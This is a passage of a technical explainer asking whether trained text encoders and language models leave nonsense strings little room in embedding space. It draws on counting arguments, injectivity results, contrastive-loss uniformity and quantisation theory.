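# Nonsense strings in learned embedding spaces: do models leave them little or no room?

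## What does it mean for nonsense to take up little of an embedding space?

Language models and text encoders work on vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. A list of 768 numbers, for example, is a point in a 768-dimensional embedding space. Training moves these points until their positions help with a task, such as predicting the next word or finding documents on the same subject. Developers train these systems mostly on meaningful text, even though almost all possible strings are gibberish.

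A common account is that an embedding space has limited room and training uses it for meaningful text, so nonsense gets almost none. People mostly offer this as an intuition. Versions of it appear in the comments on *Mapping the semantic void* (mwatkins, 2023), a LessWrong post about the open language model GPT-J. DaemonicSigil described the distinguishability of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) as "a limited resource" that training ought to use efficiently. Oliver Sourbut saw "little training pressure to finely partition the space" far from the tokens. Both were writing about single tokens. Extending the idea to whole strings of gibberish takes further steps in the argument, and the meaning of "room" tends to change in the process.

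### Tokens, encoders and four kinds of vector

Before a language model processes a text, a fixed program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and symbols from a set list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J, models from 2019 to 2021, share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An encoder is any function that turns a string of tokens into a vector. "Embedding" can refer to several different vectors, and a finding about one may not hold for another.

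The simplest kind of embedding is the token vector. A model's first layer is a table with one row of numbers per token (4,096 numbers per row in GPT-J). The rows start at random positions and, as mwatkins describes, training gradually moves them to their final positions. The table has rows for the tokens in a string of gibberish, but not for the string itself. At this level, the question about nonsense is therefore about points that no token occupies.

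The model then passes the rows through a stack of layers, most of which mix in information from elsewhere in the string. A hidden state is the vector for a given token position at a given layer. In a GPT-style model, the hidden state at the last token depends on everything before it, so it can serve as a vector for the whole string.

Search systems use a sentence embedding, one vector for a whole sentence or document. *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* (The Gradient, 2024) describes an encoder that produces this vector by averaging its output layer's token vectors.

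An autoencoder has an encoder that turns text into a vector, called a latent code, and a decoder that rebuilds the text from it. The decoder accepts any point in the space, including points the encoder never produces. Latent codes are therefore well suited to studying what a gap in the space contains, because one can pick a point in the gap and decode it.

### How rare is text among strings?

With 50,257 choices at each of 20 positions, there are 50,257²⁰ strings of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴. How many of them resemble text depends on how freely text varies, which is usually measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the next token is, on average, as hard to predict as a fair draw from 20 options. Assuming that figure, there are about 20²⁰ text-like strings, or 10²⁶, which is one in 10⁶⁸ of all the strings. Even at a perplexity of 100, only one string in 10⁵⁴ would resemble text.

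This way of reasoning goes back to 1951, when Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, had a person guess passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson letter by letter and counted the guesses each letter took. With the preceding 100 letters in view, the guesser got the next one right at the first attempt 80 times in 100. An identical twin of the guesser, who would make all the same guesses, could rebuild the text from the guess counts alone, so the counts contain as much information as the letters. Shannon used their statistics to bound the entropy of English, the average number of bits (yes-or-no choices) needed per letter, between 0.6 and 1.3. Letters picked at random from an alphabet of 27, counting the space as a letter, need 4.76 bits each.

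A source with an entropy of H bits per symbol produces about 2ⁿᴴ typical strings of length n, which together carry nearly all the probability. Its perplexity is 2ᴴ. Taken at face value, Shannon's range gives between 10¹⁸ and 10³⁹ typical passages of 100 letters, out of 10¹⁴³ possible ones. His summary figure of about one bit per letter also makes the stipulated perplexity look reasonable. A GPT-2 token covers roughly four characters of English, so one bit per letter is about four bits per token, or a perplexity of 16.

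*Is it possible to convert vector to text?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, compared the number of possible strings with the number of possible vectors for the encoder text-embedding-ada-002. One participant estimated that there are about 10²⁴⁵⁰⁰ possible embeddings and about 10⁴⁰⁹⁰⁰ strings that the encoder accepts, so that on average some 10¹⁶⁴⁰⁰ strings would have to share each vector. Another replied that most token sequences "aren't textlike at all", and that the text-like ones might be few enough to have a vector each. The arithmetic supports the reply, because the encoder's limit is about 8,200 tokens, and at a perplexity of 20 there are about 10¹⁰⁷⁰⁰ text-like strings of that length, far fewer than the available vectors.

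A sentence embedding can have more than enough bits to distinguish all short strings, including gibberish. The Gradient gives the example of 32 tokens and an embedding of 768 numbers at 32 bits each, or 24,576 bits in total. Specifying any string of 32 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, however senseless, takes about 500 bits. This capacity doesn't guarantee that an encoder retains the whole string, but encoders do retain a good deal. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token inputs exactly from their sentence embeddings.

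A single vector can also encode random text, though less of it than ordinary prose. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) describes a search for a single input vector from which a language model would reproduce a chosen text. The best model reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of text from books and up to 792 tokens of random text. Part of the difference arises because the model can partly predict ordinary prose from the preceding text, so the vector needs to supply less information. For random text, the vector has to supply nearly all of it. Because these vectors were found by search, an encoder given the same random text might produce nothing like them. Still, they make it hard to argue that nonsense gets little room because vectors cannot hold it, so any shortage must come from training.

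### The kinds of nonsense

"Nonsense" covers very different kinds of strings. Random characters, such as "xq7vkzp", match few of the longer tokens in a vocabulary built from real text, so the tokeniser splits them into short pieces, and 100 random characters take up more tokens than 100 characters of prose. Random tokens, drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, are mostly rare items such as word endings, bits of computer code and pieces of other scripts. Shuffled text is real text with its tokens in random order, so it keeps the original token frequencies but loses the syntax and meaning. A pseudoword like "flought" follows English spelling patterns and could pass for a real word the reader doesn't know.

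Results on different kinds of nonsense should not be pooled, as a crude encoder that only averages a string's token vectors shows. Shuffling a sentence leaves the average unchanged, so shuffled text covers as much of the space as real text and cannot be told apart from it. Strings of 20 tokens picked independently at random behave differently. An average of 20 independent vectors strays from the overall mean only about 22% as far as a single vector does (one over the square root of 20). A real sentence about cooking or tax law uses related words, which pull its average in a common direction, so real text can scatter more widely than the random strings. Nonsense can therefore take up as much of this encoder's space as real text or less of it, depending only on the kind of string. Practical encoders do respond to word order, but there is no reason to expect different kinds of nonsense to behave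 alike in them either.

The kinds of nonsense also differ enormously in number. Twenty different tokens have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so shuffling all 10²⁶ text-like strings every possible way yields at most about 10⁴⁴ strings, out of 10⁹⁴ possible strings. Experiments often use shuffled text because it keeps token frequencies fixed, but it is very unrepresentative of gibberish in general.

### Giving "volume" a meaning

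An encoder maps each string to a single point, and there are only finitely many strings up to any given length. A finite set of points has zero volume, so meaningful text and nonsense both occupy zero volume. The literal claim that nonsense occupies less is therefore false regardless of any measurement.

In GPT-style models, different nonsense strings do not collapse onto the same vector, so counting points instead would not show that nonsense takes up little space. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, any two different strings get different hidden states at the last token. The proof treats the distance between the two hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter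 values that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. The paper rules out the first case by constructing a parameter setting that keeps the two strings apart. It then shows that gradient descent, starting from random parameters, does not move a model into that set.

The theorem holds for every string up to the model's maximum length, including gibberish. It assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding numbers to a few bits can create collisions, but Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found none. Distinct vectors can still be very close together, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any space around each nonsense string's point.

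A workable definition of room needs a way of sampling strings and a scale. If strings are drawn from a distribution P, such as sentences from Wikipedia or 20 tokens picked at random, and encoded with an encoder f, the resulting vectors follow the pushforward distribution of P under f. The probability that this distribution assigns to a region A of the space is the probability that a string s drawn from P has f(s) in A. Each kind of nonsense has its own pushforward distribution, as does each kind of meaningful text, so a statement about where "nonsense" lands is a statement about one of these distributions.

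The covering number of a set of points at radius e is the smallest number of balls of that radius that together cover the set. A set with a larger covering number takes up more room at that scale. For a pushforward distribution, it makes sense to cover only, say, 99% of the probability, so that a few outliers don't determine the result.

The count grows as the balls shrink, and how fast it grows gives the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the cloud varies locally. Halving the radius about doubles the number of balls needed to cover a curve, quadruples it for a flat sheet, and multiplies it by about 2ᵈ for a cloud of dimension d. A long thread crumpled in a shoebox has an intrinsic dimension of one, even though it takes three coordinates to locate each of its points. For text, the intrinsic dimension is usually far below the number of coordinates. A single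 figure can mislead, though, because a cloud may be smooth in one place and ragged in another. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) introduced a statistical test of whether the neighbourhood of a token vector is smooth and relatively flat, and some of the token vectors it examined fail the test.

The covering number of a cloud with radius r and dimension d is roughly (r/e)ᵈ, where e is the radius of the covering balls. Suppose that meaningful text forms a compact cloud of radius 1 with 10 dimensions, and that some kind of nonsense forms a wider cloud of radius 3 with only 5. With balls of radius 0.1, covering the text takes 10¹⁰ balls and covering the nonsense takes about 2.4 × 10⁷, so text takes up some 400 times as much room. With balls of radius 0.5, the nonsense takes up more room, at 7,776 balls to the text's 1,024. The order flips at a ball radius of one third,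 where both take 59,049. The formula is crude (for a solid ball the true number can be larger by a factor of up to 3ᵈ), so the crossing point may move, but there is still a crossing. The cloud with fewer dimensions is smaller at fine scales and the cloud with the smaller radius is smaller at coarse ones, so which cloud is bigger depends on the scale.

The encoder hardly matters when the balls are very large or very small. If they are large enough, one ball covers each cloud. If they are smaller than the smallest gap between any two vectors, every string needs its own ball. Nonsense of 20 tokens then requires 10⁹⁴ balls and text 10²⁶, so nonsense takes up more room in any model to which the injectivity theorem applies. Nonsense as a whole can therefore take up less room than text only at scales in between. The scales that matter in practice are presumably those at which a search engine, or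 a model's next layer, treats two vectors differently.

Sampling also limits how many balls can be counted. An experimenter who encodes 10,000 strings of each kind never needs more than 10,000 balls to cover either sample, however large the underlying clouds are. Direct counts saturate quickly, so researchers generally report intrinsic dimensions or average distances instead. The example with the two clouds shows that these two measurements can disagree.

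### Three claims in one

With these definitions, the common account divides into three claims. The vacancy claim is that parts of the embedding space receive no meaningful text. The small-spread claim is that nonsense strings cover a smaller part of the space than meaningful text does. The separation claim is that nonsense strings land where little or no meaningful text does, so that a rule based on position alone could sort nearly all strings correctly. People who hold the common account tend to conflate these claims, reasoning that the space has empty regions, so nonsense must fall there and must therefore cover only a small part of the space.

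A one-dimensional embedding space is enough to show that none of these steps is valid. Suppose the vectors are points on a line from 0 to 10, and we measure spread as the length needed to cover 99% of the strings.

| Where meaningful text lands | Where nonsense lands | Vacancy | Small spread | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| evenly over 0 to 1 | evenly over 0 to 1 | true | false | false |
| 90% over 4.0 to 4.1, the rest evenly over 0 to 10 | evenly over 4.0 to 4.1 | false | true | false |
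| 99% over 0 to 4, the rest evenly over 4 to 10 | evenly over 4 to 10 | false | false | true |

When text and nonsense both lie between 0 and 1, the other nine tenths of the line is empty. When nonsense is concentrated between 4.0 and 4.1, it takes up very little room, but text is also densest there, and a rule that flagged everything in that stretch as nonsense would be wrong about nine texts in ten. In the last row, a cut at 4 correctly sorts 99% of the text and all of the nonsense, even though nonsense covers more of the line than text does and no stretch is free of text.

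The last row relies on a separation that allows exceptions. If nonsense landed only where text never does, those places would be vacant by definition, so the separation claim would imply the vacancy claim. A classifier that is right 99% of the time does not establish a separation that strict.

The vacancy claim is also the easiest to satisfy, at least for short strings. Covering a ball of radius 1 in 768 dimensions takes at least 2⁷⁶⁸ balls of half that radius, or about 10²³¹. If we put a ball of radius 0.5 around each of the 10²⁶ text-like strings of 20 tokens, together they fill at most one part in 10²⁰⁵ of that unit ball. An encoder with random, untrained parameters would leave it just as empty. Adding all the gibberish of the same length brings the total to 10⁹⁴ balls, which still fill at most one part in 10¹³⁷. For texts longer than about 180 tokens, there are so many text-like strings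 that counting alone no longer guarantees gaps of this size. The emptiness of most of an embedding space is therefore not evidence that training reserved the space for meaning. The version of the vacancy claim worth testing is about gaps between meaningful texts, inside the region that an encoder's vectors occupy.

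## What do training losses say about where nonsense should go?

A training loss is a number that measures how badly a model does its task on a given text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss over the training text. If ℓ(θ, x) is the loss on text x with weights θ, and P(x) is the share of the training text that x makes up, the average is

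L(θ) = Σₓ P(x) ℓ(θ, x)

Each training step updates the weights using the gradient of L, which is the same weighted sum with ℓ replaced by its gradient. A string that never occurs in training has P(x) = 0 and drops out of both L and its gradient, so neither depends on where that string's vector lies.

A nonsense string's vector moves anyway, because every string passes through the same weights. In the crude encoder that averages a string's token vectors, if a training step on a recipe shifts the vector for "flour" by some amount, every 20-token string that contains "flour" once shifts by a twentieth of that amount, including gibberish. More generally, a small step of size η on text x shifts the vector of another string s by approximately −η K(s, x) g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to x's vector and K(s, x) is a matrix that measures how far the two vectors depend on the same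 weights. The sum of these side effects determines where a nonsense string ends up.

Nearly all meaningful text also contributes no gradient. A corpus of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ stretches of 20 tokens, while there are about 10²⁶ text-like strings of that length, so at most one in 10¹³ contributes a gradient. The absence of a gradient therefore can't distinguish gibberish from an ordinary new sentence. The difference must come from resemblance to the training text. A new sentence about baking has much in common with thousands of training texts, and training on them moves its embedding in a consistent direction as a side effect.

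Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that language models with equal or nearly equal test loss can behave in markedly different ways. One of their case studies concerns prompts that break the rules of the training data. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) describes the set-up. The training strings all obey several rules, the prompt breaks some of them (so its probability in training is zero), and the test is whether the model's completion still obeys the others. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can do much better than chance at this on some artificial grammars, so their behaviour on impossible strings is far from arbitrary, even though the loss alone doesn't determine it.

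### Next-token prediction

A language model turns the preceding tokens, called the context, into a last-layer hidden state h. It scores each possible next token z by the dot product of h with that token's vector w_z and converts the scores into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Suppose that a context occurs many times in training, and that token z follows it with frequency p(z) while the model predicts q(z). The gradient of the loss with respect to h is then proportional to

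Σ_z (q(z) − p(z)) w_z

The sum is zero once the predictions match the frequencies, and from then on the loss exerts no further force on this hidden state. If "eggs" follows context A four times as often as "water" does, while the two words are equally common after context B, matching both sets of frequencies requires

(h_A − h_B) · (w_eggs − w_water) = log 4 − log 1 ≈ 1.39

If the odds were the same after both contexts, the right-hand side would be zero. Next-token training thus pushes two contexts apart only as far as their continuations differ. (The injectivity theorem rules out exact coincidence, not closeness.)

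Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, extended this reasoning to an idealised model trained to the lowest possible loss. They showed that contexts with the same set of possible next tokens converge to the same direction in this model, even if the frequencies of those tokens differ. A four-layer transformer trained on simplified children's stories, with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts, came close to the predicted pattern. The theory assumes at least as many coordinates as tokens, but GPT-J has only about a twelfth as many. The idealised model replaces the network with a table of freely adjustable hidden states, one for each distinct context in the training set, so a nonsense string that never occurs there has no entry.

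Token vectors follow a similar rule. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) proves, under a technical condition on the loss, that tokens which occur in the same contexts get the same vector when prediction error is zero, and that tokens with substantially different contexts stay apart when the error is small enough. Random-token strings are new combinations of tokens whose vectors have already been arranged this way by training on real text.

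Long contexts are a harder case, because almost every one occurs once and so has a single observed next token. For such contexts, the established theory of neural collapse predicts that training will eventually place those with different next tokens equally far apart, whatever they mean. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested this using small transformers and three artificial languages. In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs combined an identity number with a shade and a shape, such as "dark red" and "small circle", and the model had to output one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels alone did not indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star. Early in training, the hidden states nevertheless grouped by shared colour and shape. By epoch 10,000, those of the largest model had moved toward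 the predicted arrangement, in which position depends only on the label.

The minimum of the loss does not contain the early grouping, so the grouping must come from the way gradient descent fits a shared set of weights. The same process determines where contexts that never occur go in the embedding space. It is uncertain whether large language models resemble the early or the late stage of these experiments, though they rarely train on the same text for thousands of epochs.

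If a model predicted roughly the same broad mix of tokens after every random string, the last-layer hidden states of those strings would cluster together. This could explain why gibberish might occupy only a small region of the embedding space. This is a guess about how the model generalises, because training has not fitted its predictions after such strings.

The guess also applies only to the last layer. Suppose a web page prints a random serial number twice. In the first copy, each digit is unpredictable, so the last-layer state needs to encode little more than "another digit". To predict the second copy, however, the model has to retain the digits in lower layers, where attention can retrieve them at later positions. The loss on the second copy can therefore keep different nonsense strings far apart inside the model, even though their immediate continuations look alike.

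### Contrastive training

Developers usually train sentence encoders with a different kind of loss, called a contrastive loss. They supply positive pairs, which are texts that should get similar vectors, such as neighbouring sentences in a book. Training pulls the two vectors of a pair together and pushes them away from the vectors of other, randomly drawn texts, called negatives. The encoder typically rescales every vector to length one, so all embeddings lie on a sphere and the dot product of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them.

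Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what this loss favours. For a positive pair (x, y) and M negatives xᵢ, the loss is the average of

−log [ exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(xᵢ)·f(y)/τ) ) ]

where f is the encoder and τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the loss depends on the closest negatives. They defined two simpler quantities to go with it. Alignment is the average squared distance within positive pairs (they also allow other exponents):

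L_align = E ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²

Uniformity compares texts x and y drawn independently from the training distribution:

L_uniform = log E exp(−t ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²)

E is the average, and the positive number t sets how quickly the penalty for closeness fades with distance. If every text gets the same vector, L_uniform is 0, its worst value. Only vectors spread evenly over the whole sphere give its lowest value.

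Their limit theorem links these quantities to the contrastive loss. With τ fixed and the number of negatives growing without bound, the loss minus log M converges to

−(1/τ) E[f(x)·f(y)] + E_x log E_x′ exp(f(x)·f(x′)/τ)

where x and x′ are independent. The term on the left is lowest exactly when the two members of every positive pair share a vector. The term on the right is lowest exactly when the training vectors are uniform on the sphere, provided that some encoder can make them so. The gap between the actual loss and its limit shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of M.

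The proviso about uniform encoders is a serious one for text. Wang and Isola show that a perfectly uniform encoder exists if the inputs have a bounded probability density and at least as many dimensions as the sphere's surface. Strings are discrete and have no density, and a finite set of points cannot be exactly uniform on a sphere. However, the distribution of N points placed on the sphere to minimise the penalty for closeness approaches the uniform one as N grows. An encoder also cannot be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform when the positive pairs are altered copies of a finite set of originals, because perfect alignment gives all copies of an original the same vector.

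### Why a full sphere has no reserved room

Suppose for now that an encoder spreads its training text exactly uniformly around a circle, the simplest sphere. In this example, 90% of the text is about cooking, 9% is about law, 1% is about chess and none is gibberish. If each topic keeps to its own arc, cooking gets 324 degrees, law 32.4, chess 3.6 and gibberish 0.

If training text is distributed uniformly over any sphere, the probability that it lands in a given region equals that region's share of the sphere's surface. Training text would have zero probability of landing in a region reserved for gibberish, so that region's share of the surface would also be zero. The same reasoning applies to autoencoders that match their latent codes to a fixed prior distribution, with the prior in place of the uniform distribution.

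This is a precise version of the common account, and it supports the idea that training leaves nonsense no room of its own. Nonsense still occupies some room, because the encoder is defined on every string and has to map "xq7vkzp" to some point on the circle, where every arc is already taken up by cooking, law or chess. If nonsense strings landed without regard to topic, nine in ten would land in the cooking arc.

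The vacancy claim and the strict form of the separation claim are both false for such an encoder, because text reaches every region and leaves none for nonsense alone. Whether the looser form of the separation claim holds, which allows some errors, depends on how widely nonsense spreads. A rule that flags an arc as gibberish wrongly flags a share of the text equal to the arc's share of the circle. If nonsense were spread evenly over half the circle, flagging that half would wrongly flag half of all texts, but only 1% would be wrongly flagged if the nonsense fell within 3.6 degrees.

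The loss does not constrain how widely nonsense strings are spread over the sphere. Any encoder that minimises the loss could be changed to send every nonsense string to a single point, or to scatter them over the entire sphere, and its loss would stay the same because its outputs on all training text would be unchanged. A real network can't set its output for each string separately, so its architecture and shared weights determine which arrangement results.

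An encoder's architecture can affect where it places text even when the training loss covers that text. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) modelled data as generated from hidden factors and asked when contrastive training recovers the distances between them. If positive pairs vary only some of the factors, an arrangement that distorts those distances can reach a lower loss than a faithful one, so a good result depends on the encoder's architecture. Their experiments used synthetic data and small images. Gibberish appears in no positive pair, so the loss constrains its position even less.

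### How much would a small reserve cost?

The derivation needs exact uniformity, and near-uniform encoders can behave differently. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Gaussianization*, split the amount by which the limiting loss exceeds its minimum into a cost for misalignment and a cost for non-uniformity, which is zero only at exact uniformity. Their formula also yields the price of a reserve. Suppose text covers the sphere evenly except for an empty region with a share ε of the surface. Outside the region, text is denser than before by a factor of 1/(1 − ε). The average inside the logarithm therefore rises by at most that factor, and the loss rises by at most

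−log(1 − ε)

The loss doesn't reward a model for leaving a small region of the sphere empty, but it penalizes this very little. Leaving 1% empty raises the loss by at most about 0.01, whereas leaving half empty can raise it by up to 0.69.

A region can also be a tiny share of a high-dimensional sphere and still have room for many widely spaced points. Take the points on a 768-dimensional sphere whose cosine with a fixed direction exceeds 0.2, which places them within about 78 degrees of it. They make up roughly one part in 10⁸ of the surface, because nearly all points on such a sphere are almost perpendicular to any given direction. Removing all text from this region would raise the loss by about 10⁻⁸ at most, far too little to influence training. Yet covering the region would take more than 10²³⁰ balls of radius 0.5, so it could hold every 20-token gibberish string with ample space between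 them.

The circle therefore exaggerates how strongly uniformity counts against separation. On the 768-dimensional sphere, even with text spread evenly, if all nonsense strings shared a weak component along one direction, a rule could catch every one of them while misjudging one text in 10⁸. No term in the loss creates or prevents such a shared direction.

A good uniformity score also doesn't show that the gaps between texts have closed. An encoder with 768 coordinates could send all text to just 1,536 points, one at each end of every axis, with an equal share of text at each. With t = 2, a value that Wang and Isola often used, this encoder would score −3.97, while a perfectly uniform one would score −3.99. With t = 10, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.05, the scores would be much further apart, at −7.3 and −19.7. But even at t = 10, ten billion points placed at random would come within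 about 0.04 of the best score, and almost every location on the sphere would still have no point within a distance of 0.5. In practice, uniformity means that text isn't strongly concentrated in any broad direction, and there can still be enormous gaps at finer scales.

### How far real encoders are from uniform

For vectors of length one, the average cosine between randomly chosen pairs equals the squared length of the average vector. It is zero when the vectors are spread uniformly over the sphere. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured it for 19 encoders from 2018 to 2024, using sentences from seven standard datasets. The study also reports a participation ratio, which is roughly the fraction of dimensions the vectors use and would be 1 for a uniform sphere.

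| Encoder | Contrastive training | Average cosine of random pairs | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | yes | 0.016 | 0.222 |
| BGE-large | yes | 0.308 | 0.125 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | yes | 0.406 | 0.008 |
| E5-large | yes | 0.696 | 0.119 |
| GPT-2 | no | 0.996 | 0.003 |

Of the encoders in the table, all-mpnet-base comes closest to uniform, but even its vectors vary as if they had about 170 dimensions rather than 768. An average cosine near zero is also weak evidence of uniformity because, as Wang and Isola point out, any distribution whose mean is zero has one, including a distribution with its vectors split evenly between two opposite points.

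E5-large's vectors are far from uniform despite its contrastive training. Their average has a length of about 0.83, which puts a typical sentence about 33 degrees from the average direction. A cap of that radius covers less than one part in 10²⁰⁰ of the sphere in E5-large's 1,024 dimensions. Yet the model's participation ratio is close to that of BGE-large, so the vectors vary in many directions within that small region. Some of the lack of uniformity may be due to the test sentences, which are short and mostly English. The theorem concerns the distribution an encoder was trained on, and a narrower sample would look less uniform even if training had worked perfectly.

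GPT-2 was not trained with a contrastive loss, and its value of 0.996 is an extreme case of anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions. Contrastive training generally reduces anisotropy, but by widely varying amounts. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) links these differences to a trade-off. Evenly spread vectors tend to help with search and similarity judgements, whereas tighter groups help with classification and clustering. A developer who wants one encoder for all of these tasks therefore has reason not to spread its vectors completely evenly.

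Wang and Isola's results are another reason for caution with text. On images, encoders trained directly on alignment and uniformity matched or beat those trained on the contrastive loss. On sentences from books, the best such encoders did worse, with 73.8% accuracy against 77.5% at classifying film reviews by sentiment, and 81.0% against 83.9% for product reviews. Alignment and uniformity still correlated with performance, but they seem to capture less of what makes a text encoder work well.

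When text embeddings don't fill the sphere uniformly, nonsense could land in a region without text. E5-large, for example, crowds text into a patch surrounded by a vast region without any. If nonsense landed there, both the vacancy and separation claims would be true, but the loss gives no reason to expect this because it never moved gibberish out of the patch.

A partial counterexample comes from *Sticking to the Mean* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studied tokens that distort sentence embeddings when inserted repeatedly. In the encoder Sentence-T5-base, repeatedly adding the Romanian word "lucrarea" to one sentence of a pair pulled the pair's cosine toward 0.8, close to the average cosine between the model's token embeddings. A string with a cosine of 0.8 to many unrelated sentences lies in the crowded part of the sphere, because the empty part is far from all of them.

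## Does common text get more room than rare text?

Part of the common account is that the more often a kind of text occurs in training, the more of the embedding space it should get, so gibberish, which rarely occurs, should get very little. This holds for a perfectly uniform contrastive encoder, where each topic's share of the sphere equals its share of the training text. But real encoders are far from uniform, and most language models have no contrastive loss, so frequency could matter a great deal in them or hardly at all.

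### Placing a limited number of points

Engineers met a version of this question when they began to digitise signals. A quantiser replaces each data point with the nearest member of a fixed list of N code points, and the engineer wants the list that makes the average squared error as small as possible. If most temperature readings fall between 15 and 20 degrees, more code points should go there than between 35 and 40. Zador and Gersho worked out how many more. For large N, the best density of code points λ(x) depends on the density of the data p(x) and the number of dimensions d:

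λ(x) ∝ p(x)^(d/(d+2))

The exponent follows from a short calculation. Each code point serves a cell of volume 1/(Nλ). A cell's width grows as the d-th root of its volume, so the squared error inside it is proportional to λ^(−2/d), and the average error is proportional to

∫ p(x) λ(x)^(−2/d) dx

At the best allocation, moving a few code points from one place to another brings no gain. This requires p(x) λ(x)^(−2/d − 1) to be the same everywhere, which gives the law. The table applies the law to data that are eight times denser in one place than in another.

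| Dimension d | Code points per unit of volume, dense place relative to sparse | Code points per data item, dense place relative to sparse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 0.71 |
| 768 | 7.96 | 0.99 |

Common data get more code points than rare data in total but fewer per item, and this per-item difference nearly disappears in high dimensions. The relevant d is the dimension of the data themselves. *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (2026) states the corresponding error formula for data on a curved surface, with the surface's own dimension in place of d. If text had an intrinsic dimension of 10 inside a 768-dimensional space, the row for 10 would apply.

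The mathematics behind the exponent is secure. Dereich and Vormoor (2010), in *The high resolution vector quantization problem with Orlicz norm distortion*, credit Lloyd and Gersho with conjecturing that good lists of code points follow such a density, and Bucklew with the first rigorous proofs, in 1984. Gersho also made a conjecture about the shape of the best cells. It was still unproved for three or more dimensions when *On High-Resolution Adaptive Sampling of Deterministic Signals* appeared in 2016, but the shape affects only a constant factor in the error.

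The law depends on how one measures error and which resource is limited. Dereich and Vormoor worked through an example with normally distributed data on a line and a loss that grows exponentially with the error. Rare data then get far more code points than under squared error, because the best density of points far from the centre falls off only as 1/x² instead of exp(−x²/6). *Distributed Quantization Networks* (2012) describes the case in which the designer limits the average number of bits after compression instead of the number of code points. For data on a line, the best code points are then evenly spaced, so common values get shorter codes but no extra points.

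### What changes with a neural encoder

A quantiser starts from data with fixed positions and a known density, and strings have neither. Zador's theorem, as *Asymptotics for Optimal Empirical Quantization of Measures* (2024) states it, gives the error for data whose distribution has thin enough tails and is not purely singular, meaning that at least part of it has a density. A distribution over strings is purely singular because it puts all its probability on separate points. The encoder's vectors do have positions, but training produced them, so their density is part of what the law would need to explain.

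An encoder is limited by the number of coordinates, their precision and the weights that all strings share. It has no list of code points. Even where the law applies, it describes very long lists, and Dereich and Vormoor warn that placing code points by it may work badly when the number of code points is moderate.

The biggest difference for nonsense is that language models predict text and don't reproduce vectors, so some errors cost them much more than others. The calculation above extends to this case. If an error at x costs s(x) times as much as usual, then s(x) multiplies p(x) throughout, and the best density becomes

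λ(x) ∝ (p(x) s(x))^(d/(d+2))

The density of code points now depends on frequency multiplied by usefulness. Data that are eight times rarer get just as many code points per unit of volume if errors on them count eight times as much, and very common data get few if errors on them hardly matter. The same exponent can also appear where frequency plays no part. *On High-Resolution Adaptive Sampling of Deterministic Signals* derives where to sample a known signal, such as an image, and applies the exponent to a measure of how fast the signal changes, so the samples are densest where it changes fastest.

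### Where trained networks stretch their inputs

One way to build a good quantiser is to stretch the data and then space the code points evenly over the result. The regions stretched most get the most points. An encoder does something similar if later layers can't distinguish vectors closer together than some fixed distance. The counterpart of λ is then the factor by which the encoder magnifies a small region of its input space.

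This factor comes from the Jacobian J, the matrix of the rates at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. A tiny region of volume v becomes a patch of volume

√det(JᵀJ) · v

For example, suppose a function maps a flat sheet into three-dimensional space, stretching it by 2 in one direction and by 3 in the perpendicular direction. Then JᵀJ has 4 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 36 and areas grow by a factor of √36 = 6.

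In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared this factor before and after training. They showed that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and random weights magnifies each input by a factor that depends only on its distance from the origin. Training breaks this spherical symmetry. In small networks that sorted points on a plane into classes, magnification rose along the boundaries between the classes. Deep networks trained on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs behaved similarly. The team also found expansion in networks trained with Barlow Twins, which uses no class labels.

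The boundary between two classes often runs through a region with few examples. Typical sevens and ones, for instance, don't look much like the shapes that could be either. If room depended only on frequency, a network would compress that region. The observed expansion suggests that usefulness for the task can outweigh frequency, at least for classifiers.

This idea needs adapting for text because one can't change a string by an infinitesimal amount. One can nudge the token vectors that enter the model, but the result usually corresponds to no string. A workable substitute is to change one token and measure how far the string's vector moves. Adding "not" to a doctor's note can change everything that plausibly follows, so magnifying that difference can help a language model predict the text. Changing one character of "xq7vkzp" usually changes very little about what follows. By this analogy,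 gibberish would get little room even if it were common, because differences between gibberish strings do little to help predict what follows.

### Features that compete for dimensions

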